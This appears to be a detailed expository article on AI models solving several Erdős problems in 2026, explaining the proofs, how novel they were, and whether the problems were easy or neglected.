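The union bound also lets the proof avoid the notoriously difficult subject of how the digits of m in one base, such as 3, are related to its digits in another, such as 5, because it only adds up the chances of failure in each base. This approach doesn't work for Graham's question of whether there are infinitely many m for which C(2m, m) has no common factor with 105 = 3 × 5 × 7. By Kummer's theorem, doubling such an m must produce no carries in bases 3, 5 and 7, as is the case for 1, 10 and 756. But having no carries is rare in each base, and adding up chances can't show that three rare events ever happen together.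 Pomerance gives a heuristic argument that there should be infinitely many such m, with at least x⁰·⁰² of them below a large x, which would be about 100 below 10¹⁰⁰. Graham offered $1,000 for a proof.

Bloom has worked on this harder side himself. In 2025 he and Ernie Croot proved a weak version of Graham's conjecture, about numbers whose digits are mostly small in several bases. The full conjecture requires numbers with no carries, whereas Problem #728 requires many carries, which nearly every number has.

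### What Erdős and Pomerance had already done

Erdős had come close to #728 before he posed it. In 1968 he published a problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik* about the case without the extra factorial, where a! · b! has to divide n! alone. He proved that a + b can then exceed n by at most a constant times log n. The published solutions contain something more useful. If C is a small enough constant and k is C log m, rounded down, then for almost all m the whole product

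(m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k)

divides C(2m, m). "Almost all" means that the share of exceptions among the numbers up to x tends to zero as x grows.

This already proves part of #728. The binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) divides that product, so it also divides C(2m, m) whenever the product does. When C₁ is small enough, the theorem follows from the 1968 result in one line. But the reconstructed problem allows any constants, and the 1968 result does not cover large ones.

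The prime 2 shows why. A product of k consecutive numbers contains about k factors of 2. By Kummer's theorem, C(2m, m) contains one factor of 2 for every 1 in the binary form of m, which for a typical m is about half of log₂ m, or 0.72 log m. Once k is larger than that, the product has too many 2s. But in C(m + k, k), the k! in the denominator cancels nearly all of them. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof had to exploit that cancellation, and it does so by setting aside the single most divisible number in the product.

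Pomerance had meanwhile worked out most of the method in a 2015 paper. Since m + 1 always divides C(2m, m), he asked what he calls a naive question, whether m + k always does for any other k. No other k works for every m, but he proved that for each fixed k of at least 1, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. He splits the primes at 2k and handles the large ones with the argument about final digits above. For the small ones, he first counts the numbers with few carries, which he compares to working out how often a tossed coin lands heads. He then counts the numbers for which m + k is divisible by an unusually high prime power. He describes the results as "not particularly deep".

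Pomerance also remarks in the paper that the proof is not difficult to extend to the whole product (m + 1)…(m + k), and that k may grow with m if it doesn't grow too fast. Sothanaphan sees two differences in the AI proof. It lets k grow like log m, and its divisor is C(m + k, k) instead of the single number m + k. The second difference is the important one, as the powers of 2 show.

Forum participants wrote to Pomerance. On 11 January he replied that a modification of his 2015 argument should give a similar result, with the help of a lemma identical to the one about the most divisible number. Pomerance (2026), in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, a five-page note dated 27 January, then supplied the details. One theorem says that for almost all m, the product (m + 1)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to η log m, where η is any constant below 1/log 4, or about 0.72. The other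 says that for almost all m, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to

exp(0.8 √log m).

The second theorem implies #728 immediately and is much stronger than needed. For m near 10¹⁰⁰, log m is about 230, while the theorem's bound is roughly 190,000.

Tao had already noticed that the AI argument could go about this far. If k is exp(c √log m), m has about √log m / c digits in base p for a prime p close to k. The chance of too few carries is exponentially small in the number of digits, so for small c it stays small even after a union bound over roughly exp(c √log m) primes. Sothanaphan, working with ChatGPT, later sharpened the argument until its constants matched Pomerance's, mainly by counting actual carries instead of large digits. In base 3, for example, a digit 1 carries only if a carry arrives from the digit on its right. Including these carries raises the rate from the one third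 given by large digits alone to one half.

### Problems #729 and #401

Small changes to the #728 argument also settle the two problems that Barreto and others solved with AI on 10 and 11 January.

Problem #729 goes back to the 1968 bound. If a! · b! divides n!, then a + b can't exceed n by more than a constant times log n, and the proof needs only the prime 2. The problem is whether this bound can fail when small primes are ignored. That is, for any C, are there infinitely many a, b and n with a + b > n + C log n such that the denominator of n!/(a! · b!) contains only primes below some limit that depends on C?

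Sothanaphan answers this with a general theorem about how many carries are left over. For almost all m, for every k up to exp(c₁ √log m) and every prime p up to 2k, C(2m, m) contains at least

c₂ log m / log p

more factors p than C(m + k, k) does. Here c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants. For primes above 2k, C(2m, m) contains at least as many factors p as C(m + k, k).

Problem #728 needs only that the surplus is never negative. In #729 the factor k! is missing, so the surplus must also cover the factors of p in k!, which number at most k/(p − 1), or c log m/(p − 1) when k is c log m. Since p − 1 grows much faster than log p, the surplus is large enough for every prime beyond a limit that depends only on c. The problem allows the smaller primes in the denominator.

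Problem #401 is a more precise version of #729 that also restricts how often the small primes may appear. The same triples work because the extra condition allows each small prime to appear up to 2m times in the denominator, and each appears only O(log m) times.

### Was it a standard technique?

Every tool in the proof is standard. Kummer's theorem is from the 19th century, the Chernoff and union bounds appear in any course on probabilistic methods, and a number theorist would think of splitting the primes by size almost automatically. Kummer's theorem was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, so Aristotle could use it directly, but the Lean file includes its own proof of the Chernoff bound.

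The combination was nearly standard as well, at least for people who work on middle binomial coefficients. Anyone who knew Pomerance's 2015 paper had the overall plan and needed one more lemma, which takes a few lines to prove. Barreto accepts this, although he had every reason to promote the result. He co-wrote the Google DeepMind study, in which Feng and colleagues report him as stressing that the arguments "closely follow prior human arguments", and describe the solutions to #728, #729 and #401 as apparently inspired by Pomerance's work. They base that judgement on the similarity of the proofs, which doesn't establish whether GPT-5.2 Pro drew on that paper, on one of the many other texts that use Kummer's theorem, or on neither.

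GPT-5.2 Pro could not have answered the question by quoting the 1968 result or the 2015 theorem, because neither covers large constants. It had to recognize a question about factorials as one about carries, use the k! to cancel the excess prime factors, and choose cut-offs that worked for every prime up to 2k while k was growing. It also had to write the proof accurately enough for Aristotle to repair the errors. A good graduate student in number theory could do the same in about a week, and would probably be pleased with the result.

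Pomerance's reply supports Tao's half-day estimate and is the nearest thing to a test of it. Within a week of the first announcement, Pomerance could say how his old argument should give the result. The test is imperfect because he already knew the statement was true and is about the best-placed person in the world to prove it. A strong mathematician who had never used Kummer's theorem might have spent much of the half day discovering that it was the right tool.

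Some specialists could have solved #728 sooner. In the version of his note formatted for the journal *Integers*, Pomerance lists later work that grew out of the 2015 paper, including Kevin Ford and Sergei Konyagin's proof of his conjecture there that the share of numbers m dividing C(2m, m) tends to a positive limit, slightly more than 1/11. Specialists were therefore publishing on closely related questions, some harder than #728. None of them solved it, most likely for the reason Tao gives, which is that a sensible version of the problem had existed for only a few months.

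## Were the other solutions new?

Nobody has found an earlier solution to #728, #729 or #401. The other results in the table have more complicated histories, partly because "new" can describe either the proof or the result, and a new proof may establish a result that was already known. For these problems, correctness caused much less trouble than newness did.

### Problem #397

In 1980 Erdős and Ronald Graham asked a question about the middle binomial coefficients, the numbers that also appear in #728. Write B(m) for C(2m, m), so that B(1) = 2, B(2) = 6, B(3) = 20 and B(4) = 70. Are there only finitely many solutions to

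B(m₁) · B(m₂) · … = B(n₁) · B(n₂) · …

in which all the mᵢ and nⱼ are different?

There are infinitely many. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* gives the family that Somani obtained from GPT-5.2 Pro. For any whole number a of at least 2, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then

B(a) · B(2a + 2) · B(c) = B(a + 1) · B(2a) · B(c + 1).

For a = 2, c is 49, and the equation becomes

B(2) · B(6) · B(49) = B(3) · B(4) · B(50).

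The two smaller factors on the left multiply to 6 × 924 = 5,544, and those on the right to 20 × 70 = 1,400. The left product is 3.96 times the right. But the remaining factor on the right, B(50), is exactly 3.96 times the remaining factor on the left, B(49), so the two sides are equal.

The general case works the same way. Each B(x) is 4 − 2/x times B(x − 1), and with this rule the ratio of the smaller factors simplifies to

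4 − 1/(2a + 1)².

To cancel it, we need an x for which 2/x = 1/(2a + 1)². That x is 2(2a + 1)², which is c + 1. (The equation also holds for a = 1, but B(2) then appears twice, which the problem forbids.)

Aletheia's solution from December 2025 is the same family, written with k = a + 1. Feng and colleagues later learned that the problem was a variant of Problem 3 from the first day of China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. They note that someone in an online thread about the test had called it "too easy". *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) treats the two problems as the same.

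Somebody had also asked the question on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's questions. Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, replied with a different construction. According to Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether his argument gives infinitely many solutions, though Bloom believes it can. So neither the result nor, apparently, the method was new. The problem had stayed on the list because nobody had connected it with a competition question.

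### Problem #281

Problem #281 is more interesting because the proof and the result had different histories. It concerns congruence classes. A congruence class is the set of all whole numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by a given number, the modulus. For example, 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on form the class 1 mod 4.

Given an infinite list of moduli n₁ < n₂ < n₃ < …, we choose a remainder aᵢ for each nᵢ and delete the class aᵢ mod nᵢ from the whole numbers. Suppose that, whichever remainders we choose, the surviving numbers have density zero, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N tends to zero as N grows. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for every ε > 0, there must then be a k such that the first k deletions leave a set of density less than ε for every choice of a₁, …, aₖ.

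This is easy if the moduli are the primes. The first k deletions leave a share of (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5)… whatever the remainders are, and this product tends to zero as k grows. When the moduli have common factors, the share depends on the remainders chosen, and one choice might need far more deletions than another.

One trap is that the density of the final survivors can be zero even when the densities at the finite stages stay well above zero. This happens if step n deletes the class n mod 4ⁿ, so that the deletions are 1 mod 4, then 2 mod 16, then 3 mod 64, and so on. They remove at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the numbers, so at least two thirds survive at every stage. But step n deletes the number n itself, so no positive whole number survives every step. This isn't a counterexample to #281, because choosing the remainder 0 at every step would delete only the multiples of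 4.

This mistake is easy to make. In an online discussion of the result, one participant gave the same prompt to a DeepSeek model, which answered in much less than the 41 minutes GPT-5.2 Pro took. Its proof assumed without justification that the two densities agree in the limit. The participant then used a third model to compare the two proofs, and it classified them as equivalent.

GPT-5.2 Pro used ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that repeat the same step, to avoid the trap. In outline, the proof starts from the assumption that the answer is no. Then, for some ε > 0 and every k, some choice of remainders leaves a share of at least ε after k deletions. Because a₁ has only finitely many options, one of them must occur for infinitely many k. Among those k, one option for a₂ must also occur infinitely often, and so on. This gives a single infinite list of remainders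 that leaves a share of at least ε after any finite number of deletions.

The list could still delete every whole number, as the example with powers of 4 does. So the next step is to shift all the classes together by a random amount, chosen so that every remainder modulo every number is equally likely. Each whole number then has a probability of at least ε of surviving all the deletions. Birkhoff's 1931 ergodic theorem implies that, for almost every shift, the surviving numbers have density at least ε. This contradicts the assumption that every choice of remainders leaves density zero.

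Plain averaging would also finish the proof. Under a random shift, the average share of survivors among the numbers up to N is at least ε for every N, but if every shift left survivors of density zero, that average would tend to zero.

Tao wrote on the forum that the method impressed him less than the absence of errors. He thought the main danger was "interchanges of limits or quantifiers". The trap above is an interchange of limits. An interchange of quantifiers would be showing that each choice of remainders has its own k, then concluding that one k works for all of them.

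Tao judged the problem safely within reach of a specialist in combinatorial ergodic theory, after some thought about how to translate it into that setting. But the people who had looked at it were mostly experts in other methods, including the theory of covering congruences, which looked relevant but wasn't needed. At the time, he still considered the problem "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of a new AI solution.

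### Davenport, Erdős and Rogers

KoishiChan soon found a much older route. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Erdős studied what happens when all the remainders are 0, so that each step deletes the multiples of nᵢ. They showed that in this case, if the final survivors have density zero, the share left after k deletions tends to zero as k grows.

The other ingredient is a theorem of the British mathematician C. A. Rogers. For any finite list of moduli, the remainders that leave the most survivors are all zeros. Kucheriaviy (2026), in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*, gives it in terms of the deleted numbers. If H₁, …, Hᵣ are arithmetic progressions that contain 0, and d is density, then

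d((a₁ + H₁) ∪ … ∪ (aᵣ + Hᵣ)) ≥ d(H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hᵣ)

for all whole numbers a₁, …, aᵣ. With the moduli 4 and 6, for example, zero remainders delete 4 numbers out of every 12, because the multiples of 12 belong to both classes. The classes 0 mod 4 and 1 mod 6 never meet, and they delete 5 out of every 12.

Together the two theorems settle #281 in a couple of lines. Davenport and Erdős's theorem gives a k that works when all the remainders are 0, and by Rogers's theorem no other choice of remainders leaves more survivors. This proves more than Erdős and Graham asked for, since the density-zero assumption is needed only when all the remainders are 0, not for every choice.

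Rogers's theorem isn't hard to prove. If the moduli are all powers of one prime, the zero classes are nested, so together they delete only what the largest one does. Any other choice of remainders deletes at least as much, because it still includes a class of that size. For general moduli, the Chinese remainder theorem splits every remainder into parts, one for each prime. We can then set the parts to zero one prime at a time, and by the one-prime case the total deleted never increases.

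The theorem is less obvious than this makes it look. Kucheriaviy shows that the same inequality can fail outside the whole numbers. In a 3 × 3 grid that wraps around at the edges, a row, a column and a diagonal through the same point cover 7 of the 9 points. If the diagonal is shifted by one place, the three lines cover only 6.

Hardly anyone knew the theorem. Rogers never published it. Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth included it on pages 242 to 244 of their 1966 book *Sequences*, noting in a footnote that Rogers had told them about it. In a blog post of 19 January, Tao reported finding only three papers that cite the theorem. One was a 2007 paper by five leading experts, including Pomerance, and all five learned of the theorem from the French number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum. Tao could not find the result online, which he thought might explain why AI tools missed it. R. J. Simpson independently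 proved an equivalent result in 1986, but as a lemma in a paper about a different question.

Erdős co-wrote the 1936 paper, so it is odd that he asked the question. Tenenbaum suspected that somebody had altered the wording of the problem. Tao thought it possible that Erdős had forgotten Rogers's theorem when he and Graham compiled their long list of questions.

Tao moved #281 down a section on his wiki because of its link to the 1936 paper. Other accounts are less clear about its status. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* quotes his first verdict and adds that earlier proofs may have influenced the model, though Tao called its proof "rather different". Feng and colleagues describe the result as redundant with the literature and the AI proof as distinct from the older one, but still list #281 in their table of novel autonomous results. The wiki's later classification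 is the one to use. It credits GPT-5.2 Pro with a new proof of a result that already followed from published theorems.

### Problems #205, #652, #543 and #333

For #205, Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large n is a power of 2 plus a number m with fewer than log log m prime factors, counting repeated factors. A short construction shows that the answer is no. For any large L, the Chinese remainder theorem gives an n that is divisible by 2ᴸ and, for each k from 0 to L − 1, leaves the same remainder as 2ᵏ when divided by pₖᴸ, where the pₖ are different odd primes. Then n − 2ᵏ always has at least L prime factors, because it is divisible by pₖᴸ if k is less than L and by 2ᴸ otherwise. We can choose n to be at most about e to the power L² log L, so L is far bigger than log log n.

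GPT-5.2 Pro's result was new, as far as anyone knows, but according to Feng and colleagues, the solution resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had already posted in the site's discussion of the problem.

#652 concerns n points in the plane, ordered by the number of different distances from each point to the others, from fewest to most. The number αₖ is the smallest for which, however large n is, some arrangement gives the k-th point fewer than αₖ√n distances. The problem is whether αₖ tends to infinity as k grows.

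It does. Aletheia's proof takes the first k points and draws a circle around each of them for every distance that occurs there. That makes fewer than kαₖ√n circles. Every other point lies on k of them, one for each centre, so there are at least k(n − k) cases of a point lying on a circle. A 1998 theorem of János Pach and Micha Sharir limits how often this can happen. For these numbers of points and circles, the limit is a constant times

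n · (kαₖ)^(4/5) + n + kαₖ√n.

Comparing the two counts for large n shows that αₖ must be at least a constant times k^(1/4). GPT-5.2 Pro's later solution also reduced the problem to an existing result, but a more recent one, a theorem of Surya Mathialagan.

The labels for #652 and #281 are hard to reconcile, because both solutions follow immediately from published theorems, yet only #652 counts as new. The difference is that an AI system used the published theorem to solve #652, while a person found the published theorems for #281 after an AI had solved it another way. Nobody seems to have combined Rogers's theorem with the 1936 paper to answer #281 before January 2026, so a more generous referee might have called that result new as well.

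Less is known about whether the solution to #543 was new. The problem concerns the sums that a random subset of a finite commutative group can produce. Feng and colleagues list the solution as autonomous but don't compare it with earlier work.

Barreto and Price's Christmas problem, #333, is the clearest rediscovery. Suppose A is a set of whole numbers with density zero. Is there always a set B, with far fewer than √N elements up to N, such that every number in A is the sum of two elements of B? A set needs on the order of √N elements for its sums to cover every number up to N, so the hope was that fewer would be enough for a sparse A.

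Erdős and Donald Newman had shown in 1977 that it may not. They proved that for most sets of n numbers up to N, B must have at least n/log N or √N/2 elements, whichever is smaller. There are at most Nᵇ ways to choose b numbers up to N, and each choice produces at most b² sums. If b is below both bounds, the sums from all these choices contain only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of n numbers. To answer #333, one takes n to be about N⁰·⁶ and combines such sets at widely spaced scales. The resulting A has density zero, but B still needs on the order of √N elements at each scale.

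Feng and colleagues find it puzzling that Erdős asked the question three years after publishing the theorem that answers it. They also say the correction KoishiChan posted on the site came from their team.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

When a model's correct proof matches an older one, the model may have reproduced it from its training data. Feng and colleagues call doing this without attribution "subconscious plagiarism." People also do it when they half-remember an argument and take it for their own. But a colleague can ask them what they have read, whereas a language model's account of its training data isn't reliable.

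They are most suspicious of Aletheia's solution to #1089, a problem that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered. Aletheia never refers to that paper in its recorded reasoning, but it mentions the sequel many times. They searched the recorded reasoning for the problems they class as rediscoveries and found no sign that Aletheia had taken a solution directly from the literature. They concede that such a search can't reveal what a model absorbed in training. Users of GPT-5.2 Pro see only a summary of its reasoning, so outsiders can't make even this limited check on the January solutions.

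The suspicion is hardest to dismiss for #397. People had discussed the Chinese test problem online since 2012, and two models from different companies produced exactly the same family of solutions, although others were possible, such as Elkies's construction and the families a forum user later posted. But the derivation is short. Comparing the step from B(a) to B(a + 1) with the two steps from B(2a) to B(2a + 2) leads to this family, so two solvers could easily have found it independently.

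GPT-5.2 Pro is much less likely to have copied its proof of #281. The older solution depends on a theorem that Tao could not find online and that the model's proof doesn't use. The training data could have included a similar ergodic argument, but nobody has identified one. It certainly included Birkhoff's theorem, but any specialist would know that theorem too, and applying a famous theorem to a new problem is ordinary mathematics.

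The worry about #205 is slightly different, because van Doorn's heuristic was on the page where the model's users found the problem. Van Doorn deserves credit for the idea whether or not GPT-5.2 Pro had seen it, and the AI solution deserves credit for a complete proof. Aletheia's solution to #652 explicitly relied on earlier work by Pach and Sharir, but it cited a theorem in a 1992 paper that Feng and colleagues could not find, and it got the exponents wrong. They corrected the citation and the exponents in the published version.

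They were also struck by how many of these results turned out to be old. In their experience, mathematicians today very rarely announce a result that is already in the literature. They attribute this to many AI solutions being so simple that they would attract no attention if a person had found them. They think it plausible that people had also found the solutions with no known precedent, perhaps as special cases of more general theorems, but never published them because they seemed unimportant.

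## Which features made these problems tractable for AI?

Six features could explain why AI solved the January problems. Perhaps hardly anyone had worked on them, or they had short proofs by standard techniques, or the literature already contained something close. Perhaps one example or construction was enough to settle the question, or the wording was faulty, or the statement was easy to write in Lean.

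The table shows which features each of nine problems has. It includes #659, which Benjamin Grayzel solved in mid-January with Google's Gemini. It omits #543 because too little is public about how its solution relates to earlier work.

| Problem | Earlier work on the question itself | Short proof, known method | Close earlier result | A construction settles it | Faulty wording | Easy to state in Lean |
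|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #333 | Answered in 1977 | Yes | Yes | By counting | No | Yes |
| #728 | None found | Yes | Yes | By counting | Yes | Yes |
| #729 | None found | Yes | Yes | By counting | No | Yes |
| #401 | None found | Yes | Yes | By counting | No | Yes |
| #397 | Olympiad test, MathOverflow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| #205 | Heuristic on Bloom's site | Yes | None known | Yes | No | Yes |
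| #281 | None found | Yes | Yes, but unused | No | Suspected | Yes |
| #652 | None found | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| #659 | 2014 blog post | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

"By counting" means the proof shows that a suitable example exists without writing it down. "No" under faulty wording means only that nobody has reported a fault.

### The features that recur

All nine problems have a short proof by a known method. This was almost inevitable, since a model working alone for 15 or 40 minutes was unlikely to finish a long argument. A proof can also be short because somebody else did the hard part, as Pach and Sharir did for #652. Feng and colleagues similarly judge that none of Aletheia's five new full or partial solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are graduate-student exercises, "given the existing literature".

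Eight of the nine problems, all except #205, had a close earlier result. That result didn't always help the model, as #281 shows. A close result is a sign that the question is closely related to well-studied ones, but the proof may not have come from it.

Some of these nine problems had received more attention than the word "neglected" suggests. People had already answered #333 and #397 and come very close on #659. But nobody had connected that work with Bloom's list, and none of the published accounts of the nine problems describes a serious attempt that failed.

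For seven of the nine, it is enough to show that something exists. Such questions suit a model because it can guess a candidate and test it, and a wrong guess wastes almost no effort. The construction can be very simple. In #654, which Aletheia partly solved in December, Erdős asked whether, among n points with no four on a circle, some point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3ᵏ, and half on the horizontal axis, at ±2ʲ, with all the exponents at least 10. Every point is equally far from both members of each mirror-image pair on the other axis, so it has fewer than three quarters of n different distances. No four of the points lie on a circle, because that would require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2. The answer is therefore no, although a version that also forbids three points on a line remains open. Feng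 and colleagues say the counterexample is so simple that one wonders how carefully anyone had thought the problem through.

A construction isn't necessary, however. Problems #281 and #652 both needed an argument that covers every case.

Faulty wording was a much smaller factor in the January results than in #124, the November problem that was easy because its statement lacked a condition. Of the nine problems, only #728 had a known fault, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved the repaired version.

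All nine statements are easy to write in Lean, but we can't judge from this whether the problems are easy, because much harder problems are also easy to state in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test for AI built from the open problems that Bloom considered the most difficult and interesting. All 68 of its conjectures are stated in Lean, and 50 of the statements were already in Google DeepMind's public collection.

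It doesn't guarantee a practical Lean proof either. Grayzel asked for one for #659 and learned that Lean's main library lacked large parts of the number theory involved. Aletheia worked in ordinary mathematical English, partly because little of the research literature exists in Lean. In January, Lean mainly helped people who couldn't judge a proof show others that it was correct.

The subject matter also helped. Quanta Magazine notes that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. But this applies equally to the famous and obscure problems on the list, so it explains why people tried AI on Erdős problems but not why AI solved these particular ones.

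### AI's breadth and experts' attention

The features that best fit the cases are that the problems had short proofs using known tools, and that nobody who had those tools had a reason to use them. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, calls such problems "attention-bottlenecked". In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, he said that even an idle question that needs little cleverness can take him a few days, which he would rather spend on something more exciting. With a model, trying what he called "the first dumb thing you would think of" takes very little effort.

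Tao similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that current models were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit". He described this as tedious, thankless work that people don't want to do.

Tao's estimates show why even an expert who could easily solve some of these problems had good reason not to work through the list. If an expert could solve the same one or two percent of the open problems as the AI tools, but couldn't tell beforehand which ones, and spent half a day on each problem, each success would take 25 to 50 working days. Most of the successes would be too small to publish.

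Breadth of knowledge matters as well as patience. Litt pointed out that in specialized areas, perhaps ten people know what the words in a problem mean, but a mathematics student can understand most Erdős problems. Few people who understood the question also knew the right method, which could come from a different field, as it did for #281. Grayzel's professor, who checked the solution to #659, said that it combined number theory with geometry and that not many people know both. A language model's training data covers all these fields.

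This breadth also makes the models' successes harder to interpret. Litt observed that a person often needs a lot of reasoning to work out that some intermediate result ought to be true before they can look it up or prove it. A model that has absorbed the literature may recall the result instead, so it can rely mostly on knowledge to solve a problem that would take a person ingenuity. Litt added that in areas such as algebraic geometry, models tended to look for a near match in the literature and then add a step or two.

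Feng and colleagues conclude that "the right expert" could easily have solved any of the open questions they answered, and that such experts have limited time. Pomerance's quick reply about #728 is some direct evidence of this, but for most of the other problems the conclusion is an informed opinion.

### Signs of an easy problem

If experts lacked time rather than ability, it would have helped to know which problems deserved half a day. One sign, according to Tao's wiki, is that a problem is stated only once in the literature, with little record of follow-up work. He writes only that this "suggests" the problem belongs to the long tail, which fits his warning that difficulty is hard to judge in advance.

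Feng and colleagues cite only one source in Erdős's writings for several of the solved problems, including #333, #397, #652 and #659. A search limited to single-source problems would have missed #124, which Erdős stated in three papers.

A bigger weakness is that the sign picks out far too many problems. January's AI tools failed on the great majority of the open problems they tried, including many obscure ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI work in formal mathematics, makes the same point: "Problem obscurity is not difficulty". Nobody knows how hard a neglected problem is until someone works on it. Tao's sign can help a user avoid the famous problems, but it can't show which of the obscure ones are easy.

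Counting citations doesn't work much better. Litt found 14 citations to the 1996 paper that contains the hard version of #124, which is few for a mathematics paper of that age. But the paper contains many problems, so most of those citations probably have nothing to do with this one. Citation counts can also mislead for famous problems, since many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis without making any progress on it.

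### How Grayzel chose #659

Grayzel, an amateur, described in unusual detail how he picked a problem. He came across Bloom's site around Thanksgiving and guessed that some of its more than 700 open problems had never been tried. He looked for one with no serious attempts and no prize, preferably with a few comments to steer the search and an answer he could check himself. He used the site's button for a random open problem and remembers #659 as the third to come up. It had no prize, no serious attempts and one comment. He says he isn't sure whether his criteria or "dumb luck" played the bigger role.

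Erdős asked in 1997 whether n points in the plane can have at most a constant times n/√log n different distances overall, while every four of the points have at least three different distances between them. A square grid meets the first condition but not the second, because the corners of any square in it have only two different distances between them, the side and the diagonal.

Gemini's answer was to stretch the grid, keeping the points 1 apart in one direction and √2 apart in the other. The squared distance between two points is then always x² + 2y² for some whole numbers x and y. Four points with only two distances between them can form just six shapes. One is a square, another consists of four corners of a regular pentagon, and the remaining four all contain an equilateral triangle. The stretched grid avoids all of them:

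- **Squares.** A quarter turn takes the step (x, y√2) to (−y√2, x), which is not a step between grid points unless x and y are both 0.
- **Equilateral triangles.** The area of an equilateral triangle is √3/4 times its squared side, and here the squared side is a whole number. But any triangle with its corners on the stretched grid has an area equal to √2 times a fraction, and the two can't be equal.
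- **Pentagon corners.** The squared diagonal of a regular pentagon is (3 + √5)/2 times its squared side. That ratio is irrational, but the ratio of two whole numbers never is.

A 1912 theorem of Paul Bernays implies that the number of whole numbers up to X of the form x² + 2y² is roughly a constant times X/√log X. If the n points fill a square region, all the squared distances are at most a constant times n, so the number of distinct distances is as small as Erdős asked.

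Very little of the solution was new. Grayzel's paper, *Solution to a Problem of Erdős Concerning Distances and Points* (2026), credits Pieter Moree and Robert Osburn with earlier constructions from stretched grids and cites Adam Sheffer's discussion of them. It adds about one line, showing that the grid also avoids the pentagon corners. Feng and colleagues located essentially the same result in a 2014 blog post by Sheffer, which also lacked the pentagon case.

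Gemini proposed the stretched grid in its first reply, but the proof took longer. Grayzel noticed that the proof skipped one of the six shapes, and GPT-5.2 found that it cited the wrong theorem for the total. Grayzel then spent a few hours checking the argument by hand before taking it to his professor.

His method was close to Tao's sign, and usefully added that a construction would be enough. But it is a single success, and subject to the reporting bias Tao warned about.

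### Does every solved problem look easy?

Tao's half-day estimate relied on hindsight, and the label "low-hanging fruit" is open to the same objection. If mathematicians call a problem low-hanging fruit whenever AI solves it, the label can never be wrong, and it gives no information about the problem or the AI. When Tao used the phrase about #124, a physicist complained in an online discussion that people in his field who say afterwards that something should have been easy are wrong more often than right.

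Litt, who is skeptical of AI hype, takes the worry seriously. He thinks the finished proof is often the best guide to a problem's difficulty, but he calls judging this way "a little dangerous" because it lets people change the standard after a problem is solved. Mathematicians do this to their own work too. Litt and Aaron Landesman solved a 40-year-old problem but did not publish the result in the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's top journal, because in retrospect the solution wasn't that interesting.

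The same objection applies to the later consensus. Liu reports in November 2026 that the January problems are "generally regarded as low-hanging fruit" and describes #728 as open but minor. Because this agreement formed after the results, it can't show that anyone would have called the problems low-hanging fruit beforehand.

Some of the evidence is older than the AI solutions, though, so hindsight can't have affected it. The organizers of China's 2012 selection test judged a variant of #397 suitable for school students in a timed test. Pomerance called his results "not particularly deep" in 2015, when he had no AI proof to play down. Sheffer published his near-solution to #659 in a blog post. This evidence is strongest for #397. It is weaker for #281 because the older route to that result was so obscure, and an earlier proof shows that people could reach a result but not that it was easy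 to reach.

Different AI systems also kept solving the same problems. Of the 13 problems for which Aletheia found a new result or an existing solution in December, other people had independently found solutions to five by the end of January, before Google DeepMind published anything. The solutions could differ in detail, as with #659, where Aletheia used a grid based on √7 instead of √2. About 700 problems were open, so this much overlap is hard to explain unless these problems were easier for AI than the rest. But Litt notes that models resemble one another far more than mathematicians do and tend to solve the same benchmark problems. The overlap is therefore better evidence of what is easy for a model than of what is easy for a person.

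Anyone could also have checked beforehand for recorded attempts, as Grayzel did, but their absence is better evidence that the problems were neglected than that they were easy.

The best reply to the objection is that mathematicians have refused to apply the label to some other problems that AI solved. Bloom had long criticized the use of his list as a benchmark, and he still says that many of the AI solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But Adamczewski and Bloom make an exception for #90, #146 and #183, which AI solved later in 2026. These problems were famous in their fields and already had numerous papers and partial results, and Bloom did not decide after AI solved them that they had been easy all along.

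Bloom chose 68 hard problems before anyone had solved them, so hindsight could not have influenced his judgement of their difficulty. In the first round, with a budget of $300 per problem, the best of five models scored 3 percent and the others scored zero. His judgement held up well at first, though Epoch AI (2026) reports that people or AI systems have since solved 17 of the 68. Nobody published a matching list of easy problems before January. A high success rate on such a list would have been much better evidence for Tao's view than any inspection of finished proofs.

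The "lowest hanging fruit" label would have been harder to defend if the problems had a trail of papers with partial results (as #90 had), if specialists hadn't recognized a proof's main idea, or if other people had gone on to use a proof. Litt suggests waiting five years to see how many new results rely on a proof's ideas. Experts could also have tested the half-day estimate by spending that long on untouched problems from the tail. If they had failed on ones that AI then solved, the estimate would have been refuted. Of the January problems, #281 comes closest to counting against the label, since capable people had looked at it and missed a short proof, though Tao thought it within a specialist's reach.

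## How often did AI fail on the same list?

The table lists nine results from January. That would be a 45 percent success rate if people had tried AI on 20 problems, but 1.3 percent if they had tried it on all of the roughly 700 open problems. The people who announced solutions seldom said how many problems they had tried, so we can't tell from the announcements alone which rate is closer to the truth.

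Tao estimated that the tools of the time had a success rate of one or two percent. At that rate, someone who runs a model on 700 open problems gets 7 to 14 solutions and 686 to 693 failures. A dozen solutions can produce a month of headlines, while few people hear about the failures. More users make this distortion worse, because if 20 people run similar models through the whole list, they will mostly solve the same dozen problems but fail nearly 14,000 times in total.

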